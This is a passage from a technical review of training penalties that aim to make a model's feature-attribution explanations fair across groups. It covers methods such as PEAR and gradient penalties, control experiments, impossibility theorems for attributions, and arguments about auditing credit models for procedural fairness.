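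For chest X-rays, the constraints were based on sex. On a pneumonia dataset, accuracy stayed at 87%, AUC fell from 0.888 to 0.847, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.014 to 0.048. The paper's abstract reports a 13% improvement in fairness, but this measures the ratio of error rates rather than the difference between them. On a larger dataset with 14 diseases, the gap fell for eight diseases, rose for four and stayed the same for two. The average gap fell from about 6.1 to 4.8 points, and accuracy did not change.

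Shahbazian did not compare ECGL with a fixed penalty or any other fairness method, and did not measure whether men's and women's explanations became more alike. The advantage of constraints over weights therefore remains untested for explanation disparity.

### Training explainers to agree

A person's explanation can also change because the bank switches explainers. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, introduced an early training method against this, called PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). In each round the computer explains the same prediction with the plain gradient and with Integrated Gradients, then rewards the network if the two lists correlate:

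$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda\left[0.75\,r_{\text{rank}} + 0.25\,r\right]$$

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the contributions, and r_rank is the correlation between their ranks. The published formula has a plus sign before λ, which must be a misprint because it would reward disagreement.

Agreement also improved between explainers not used in training. On a housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME put in the same order rose from 56% to 79%. The table shows how much the training reduced accuracy (%), with a linear model for comparison.

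| Dataset | Linear model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

On the housing data, setting λ to 0.5 halved the network's advantage over the linear model. It also made the network more like a linear model, for which the plain gradient is the same everywhere and so matches the average gradient that Integrated Gradients uses. This only partly explains the improved agreement, because weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's parameters small, made networks similarly linear but hardly improved agreement.

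The researchers added random features to the data to check that the explainers had not simply become uninformative. On Electricity, LIME ranked at least one random feature among its top five for 11.8% of predictions without PEAR and 9.1% with it. For SHAP on the housing data, the share rose from 8.7% to 20.4% with PEAR.

Schwarzschild and colleagues did not compare groups, so PEAR could make explainers agree for men but not for women. The method is relevant because different explainers can lead to different conclusions about a stability gap, as they did in the GESD study.

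### Noise, other explainers and other populations

A developer who accepts lower accuracy and longer training to use a fairness penalty needs to know whether the gain holds outside the training conditions. Researchers have only partly tested this.

Researchers have made the most progress in testing with other explainers. Wang and colleagues' improvement persisted under SHAP, and Talukdar and colleagues' persisted under both Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Nobody has published such a test for FairX or CEC. Popoola and Sheppard leave other explainers to future work in the FairX paper and warn in the CEC paper that SHAP might give different results for consistency.

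No study appears to have tested whether a fairness penalty still reduces the explanation gap after small changes to the input. GESD and MESD measure stability under noise, but Popoola and Sheppard applied them to networks found in their searches and to methods for fairer outcomes. The sensitivity tests for FairX and CEC varied only the penalty weights. A simple test would be to add noise to each test record, recalculate the explanation gap and report how much of the original reduction remains.

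There also seems to be no test of whether explanations stay fair in another population. Kennedy and colleagues came closest when they trained on social media posts and tested on news articles, but they checked the decisions, not the explanations. Shahbazian notes that ECGL has not been tested on data from other hospitals.

In the linear example for the FairX penalty, halving the weight on income cut the penalty from 0.64 to 0.16, because men and women who repaid differed by 1.0 in average income and only 0.1 in average savings. If a second bank adopted the model but its male and female customers differed by 0.1 in income and 1.0 in savings, the penalty would be 0.256 for the original model and 0.252 for the retrained one. The second bank would lose accuracy by using the retrained model and barely reduce the penalty. The five-fold cross-validation in the FairX and CEC studies could not reveal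 this problem, because each model's training and test records came from the same dataset.

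## Whether the explanation is what makes the penalty work

A network trained with an explanation penalty often does better on a fairness measure, but the explanations may not be the reason. Any extra term in the loss changes how a network learns. It can make the network smoother, weaken its fit to the training data or push its predictions towards a constant, and each of these can narrow a gap between groups. Researchers working on images encountered this problem before most fairness studies appeared, and some designed experiments to separate the causes.

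### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced the explanation penalty for neural networks in *Right for the Right Reasons*. One of their motivating cases is a hospital model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was in the records because asthmatic patients had received better care, but using the model to prioritize patients would have endangered them.

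Their remedy is for an expert to mark the features that should not matter:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to record n, and 0 otherwise. ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. The middle term grows when a small change in a feature marked irrelevant would change the predicted probabilities, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

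Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test set. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares.

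A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of the explanation matters. Two rules each classified a set of small coloured images perfectly, one based on the corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised its use of the corner pixels, it learned the top-row rule. General smoothing could not explain why the choice of penalised pixels determined which rule the network learned.

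Marking the right pixels as irrelevant also reduced the amount of training data needed. The network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples when every pixel except the corners was marked as irrelevant, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Marking the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough.

In these experiments the researchers had planted the misleading feature or knew the rules, so they could place the marks exactly. They noted that marking every feature shrinks all the gradients, which by itself can improve performance on new data. An improvement after adding a penalty therefore doesn't show that the marks were in the right places.

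### Irrelevant image regions worked as well

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph, such as what colour a banana is. It can often answer "yellow" without using the photograph. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. Two methods, HINT and SCR, penalise a model when its answer is not sensitive enough to the image regions that people consider relevant. Both raised test accuracy by eight or nine percentage points.

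In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Regions favoured by the penalty | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

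The choice of region made a difference of at most 0.2 points. Networks trained on relevant regions and those trained on irrelevant or random ones were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalties worked by weakening the network's fit to the training data, which made it rely less on the usual answers. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. On a related dataset where the usual answers are the same in the training and test sets, the penalties lowered accuracy by about three points even when they used the relevant regions.

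To check this account, the researchers replaced the penalty with one that pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This penalty uses no image regions or explanations. Applied to 1% of the training data, it raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

The relevant regions did affect the explanations somewhat, since networks trained on them relied on a relevant region more often than the other versions did. But in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

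Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that the test conditions were poor. The networks receive a processed version of the image that often lacks the object the question is about, so a penalty can direct them to a "relevant" region that contains nothing useful. They found that the methods can be much more effective when this is corrected. Their finding supports further work on such penalties, but it doesn't show that the original gains came from the choice of region, because random regions produced them just as well.

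### Better predictions without better attributions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether networks with better attributions also make better predictions. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In the training set, most of the sick patients came from one collection and most of the healthy ones from the other. The test set reversed this, so a network that had learned to predict illness from the collection would do badly. A second task, detecting pneumonia, similarly reversed the link between illness and the angle of the X-ray.

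The researchers had masks marking the relevant anatomy, and compared several ways to use them. ActDiff penalises a network if its internal representation changes when the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. GradMask and Ross and colleagues' penalty both shrink gradients outside the mask. As a control, the researchers also trained a network without any penalty on images in which the pixels outside the mask were already shuffled. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most influential pixels, divided by the total area they cover together.

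| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pixels only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff predicted best but did not improve the overlap. GradMask had the best overlap but predicted no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, both methods improved both measures, but the highest average AUC came from shuffling the pixels, which involves no explanation and did not improve the overlap, though its results varied a lot between runs. Across all the trained networks, those with better attributions tended to predict better only on artificial images, where the misleading feature was a box in a known corner.

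Ross and colleagues' penalty may have failed here partly because of its formula. With two classes, the derivative inside the penalty equals the derivative of the network's underlying score multiplied by 1 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability. At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero, however much the network relies on the background. GradMask uses the difference between the two class scores, which avoids this problem. If a lender used the original formula, the penalty would have almost no effect for the most borderline applicants.

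Viviano and colleagues caution that misleading features can also lie inside a mask, and that they tested only small medical datasets with extreme differences between training and test data. Their results are still evidence against treating a better attribution as proof that a model has improved.

### A control for fairness penalties

A fairness study could run a similar control by training one network with the true group labels in the penalty and another with the same labels shuffled, then measuring both on the true groups. Suppose the statistical parity gap is 0.18 without a penalty, 0.10 with the true labels and 0.12 with the shuffled ones. Three quarters of the improvement would then occur even when the labels in the penalty don't identify who is a man and who is a woman.

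Wang and colleagues' gradient penalty could plausibly smooth the whole network even if the groups were random, because it would still make the gradients of similar people more alike. Shuffling the group labels would also help reveal whether the network had collapsed towards a constant prediction, since a strong enough penalty could cause that collapse with either the real or the shuffled labels.

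For FairX, shuffled labels would be a poor control. Two random sets of customers have almost the same average income, so the two reference points would nearly coincide and the penalty would almost vanish. A better control would keep the gaps between the reference points but assign them to the wrong features. In the earlier linear example, men and women who repaid differed by 1.0 in average income and 0.1 in average savings, so the control would use reference points that differ by 0.1 in income and 1.0 in savings. For hate speech, researchers could penalise the attributions of ordinary words that are as common as the identity words.

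The fairness studies mainly compare penalised networks with unconstrained ones and with methods that aim for fairer outcomes. These comparisons can show that a penalty improves a score, but not why. Wang and colleagues did assign people to groups at random in one experiment, but they rewarded different explanations instead of penalising them.

Viviano and colleagues' pixel shuffling also has a counterpart in loan data, which is deleting the suspect features before training. On the four datasets that allowed a comparison, deletion achieved about the same procedural fairness as Wang and colleagues' penalty and lost less accuracy on average.

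### When explanation constraints save data

There is also theory on when explanations should help. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, start from the idea that a constraint on explanations rules out some models. With fewer candidates left, a developer needs less labelled data to find a good one. They proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the trained model's error on new data satisfies

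$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \mathrm{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}) + 2R_n(\mathcal H_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term on the right is the error of the best model that satisfies the constraint. R_n measures how well the remaining models could fit random labels on n records, and so how easily one of them could perform well by chance. τ is the permitted violation, and ε accounts for checking the constraint on only some records. Tightening the constraint lowers R_n, but it raises the first term if it rules out the best model.

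Expert knowledge can greatly reduce the number of labelled records needed. For example, if an expert knows the direction of a 1,000-feature linear model's gradient to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and the data are spread evenly over a sphere, the bound on R_n falls to about a tenth of its usual value. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so reaching the same value without the expert would take about 100 times as many labelled records.

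An expert who knows the gradient to within 6 degrees almost knows the model already, but a fairness penalty doesn't supply that kind of knowledge. It requires only that explanations be alike across groups, and many bad models meet that requirement, including one that ignores every feature. If an extra year of work experience predicts repayment better for men than for women, the penalty also rules out the most accurate model. The theorem concerns overall error, so it doesn't show that a constraint would narrow a gap between groups.

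In experiments, Pukdee and colleagues found that even rough explanations can help when labels are scarce. For restaurant reviews, they used simple rules written by experts, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Their method alternates between two models. The first satisfies the constraint as far as possible while staying close to the second, and the second learns from the labelled data and from the first model's predictions on unlabelled data. This method was more accurate than the alternatives in most settings, but ordinary training caught up when there were enough labels.

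In a test with artificial data and a small neural network, simply adding a penalty to the loss produced gradients that were further from the correct ones on new records than those from the two-model method. A fairness study should therefore measure explanation gaps on records outside the training set, as the studies of FairX and CEC did.

### What an attribution reveals

A penalty on attributions is useful only if attributions reflect what a model does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can fail to do this. Their main theorem covers explainers that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the contributions add up to the change in output. Linear means that a feature with a separate effect gets the same credit as it would on its own.

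Suppose a bank scores men and women differently on income, measured in units above the income of a reference applicant of the same sex. A man's score rises steadily from 0 at the reference point to 1 at two units. A woman's score rises from 0 to 2 at one unit, then falls to 1 at two units. For a man and a woman who are both at two units, Integrated Gradients gives income the same contribution of 1, but a pay rise would increase the man's score and reduce the woman's.

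The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses a rule based on one applicant's attribution to decide whether more income would help. If the rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model in which more income hurts, it will be right at most 10% of the time for some models in which more income helps. A rule that ignored the attribution and randomly answered "hurts" 90% of the time would do as well.

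Bilodeau and colleagues state the limits of this worst-case result. It requires models flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than far away, so it doesn't apply to linear models. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. In the example, the gradient is 0.5 for the man and −1 for the woman, which reveals the difference.

The researchers also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but no better on images.

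The theorem is a smaller problem for an auditor than for an individual applicant, because it concerns a single attribution and an auditor collects attributions for hundreds of people. In the bank example, a man and a woman who each have one unit of income would get contributions of 0.5 and 2, which would make the unequal treatment obvious. Averaging a penalty over many people helps in the same way, but only if the training data contain enough people at each level of income.

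Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a separate limit that concerns retraining. If two features, such as postcode and income, are strongly correlated and similarly important, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse their ranking. An audit of whether the model relies more on postcode than on income is then equally likely to produce either answer, and audits of two separately trained copies will produce opposite answers half the time.

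It is less clear how similar the two features have to be. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the ranking flipped 48% of the time when the features' effects differed by 0.2. In a finer version of the same test, the ranking never flipped at that difference.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie when neither feature clearly leads. The average would show a bank what its training procedure tends to produce. It wouldn't replace an audit of the model in use, because the seed can change which feature a model really relies on, and applicants face only one model. The result matters more for research on penalties, because anyone who compares one penalised network with one unconstrained network may mistake a change of seed for an effect of the penalty.

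### The argument that audits cannot certify fairness

In their survey of May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after training can never certify procedural fairness. They define explanations as fair if, among people with the same relevant features, the explanations are distributed in the same way in every group. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. An explainer such as SHAP or LIME learns about a model only from the model's outputs on the records it queries.
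2. A fair model and an unfair one can give the same outputs on all of those records and still differ elsewhere.
3. The explainer will then produce the same explanations for both models.
4. Fair-looking explanations therefore cannot prove that a model is fair.

The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't support the survey's broader conclusion that explanations after training are "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness. The first premise isn't true of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, which are computed from the model's weights. An auditor with the weights can also rule out some kinds of unfairness directly, for example by confirming that nothing in the network depends on the recorded sex.

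The second premise matters most when an auditor's queries don't resemble real cases. Suppose the auditor instead draws 3,000 of the bank's past decisions at random, confirms that the outputs are the ones the bank used, and finds no unequal treatment. The auditor can then be 95% confident that such treatment affects fewer than about one decision in 1,000. This isn't proof, and it covers only the kinds of unequal treatment the test can detect, but regulators accept statistical evidence in many other fields.

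The survey adds that an audit gives "a lower bound on procedural fairness", but this seems to be a lower bound on unfairness instead. An audit that finds a disparity shows that there is at least that much unfairness, and it may have missed more.

Popoola and Sheppard also make the causal argument that an auditor cannot determine from the data alone how an explanation would change with an applicant's sex. Nobody observes the same applicant as both a man and a woman, so the auditor has to assume which other features, such as occupation, would change too.

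Both arguments also apply to explanation penalties. A developer has the model's weights and can therefore train on the attributions. But a fair and an unfair model can have the same attributions on every training record, and therefore the same penalty, so a penalty of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair any more than a perfect audit does. The causal problem also remains, because training uses the same kind of data as auditing. CEC deals with it by relying on an expert's list of relevant features, and an auditor could use the same list.

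### Models that are interpretable by design

Popoola and Sheppard, who developed several of the training methods, compare three approaches against five requirements. "Yes" means that an approach can meet the requirement by design, not that every model built that way does.

| Requirement | Explained after training | Penalised during training | Interpretable by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar people get similar explanations | Partly | Yes | Yes |
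| Explanations don't change with the protected attribute | No | Partly | Yes |
| Explanations are distributed alike across groups | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on an explanation costs each group the same | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| All groups can understand and use their explanations | No | No | Partly |

Their examples of interpretable models are scorecards, which add up points for each feature, and concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then base the decision on them. By this comparison, interpretable models are better than penalised ones, which weakens the case for a penalty.

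The first two columns are hard to compare because an audit measures a model, while a penalty changes it. To find out whether a penalised model meets a requirement, someone still has to compute explanations after training, and those explanations have all the limits listed in the first column.

The third column is also too favorable to interpretable models. A scorecard that deducts 40 points from anyone listed as "wife" is easy to read and still unfair, but an auditor can at least see the deduction without an explainer. Concept models are less transparent than they look because, according to the survey, information about a protected attribute can leak into the predictions. Interpretability can also reduce accuracy, as it did for Schwarzschild and colleagues' linear models.

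### Auditing with a measure that training did not target

A model can be trained to produce explanations that look fair while it still discriminates. An explanation penalty rewards fair-looking explanations, and the developer hopes that the model's behaviour will improve too. An auditor should therefore use a measure that the training did not target.

Testing with a different explainer is a good start. Wang and colleagues did this by training on gradients and then testing with SHAP. But explainers can share weaknesses, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

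Querying the model directly is safer. An auditor could add $5,000 to the income of similar men and women and compare how much their scores rise. If the average increase is 0.10 for men and 0.04 for women, the model rewards income unequally, whatever the attributions look like. For a yes-or-no feature such as sex, the auditor can test the effect of switching the value, which a gradient describes poorly.

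Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough queries will reliably show whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries detect sensitivity to a group of ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That number is manageable for a small credit model, but it grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

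The audit measure also has to stay separate from training. If a developer tries 25 penalty weights and keeps the network with the best audit score, the measure has become part of training. The auditor would then need new records and preferably a new measure.

Penalties can change a model's behavior as well as its explanations. Ross and colleagues judged their digit networks by accuracy on new images, which involves no explanations, and the penalty restored it. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty reduced false alarms on news articles. There is also a mathematical reason to expect a penalty on gradients to change behavior. If the gradient with respect to income never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, raising income by 5 units cannot change the score by more than 0.05. Training enforces the limit on the gradient only near the training records, so the limit on the score applies only there.

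The reason a penalty works affects what data and how much training time a bank needs, even if the bank only cares that direct tests confirm its model treats men and women more equally. If a penalty with shuffled labels worked just as well, the bank could try ordinary ways of smoothing a network, such as weight decay, which need no group labels and add almost nothing to the training time.
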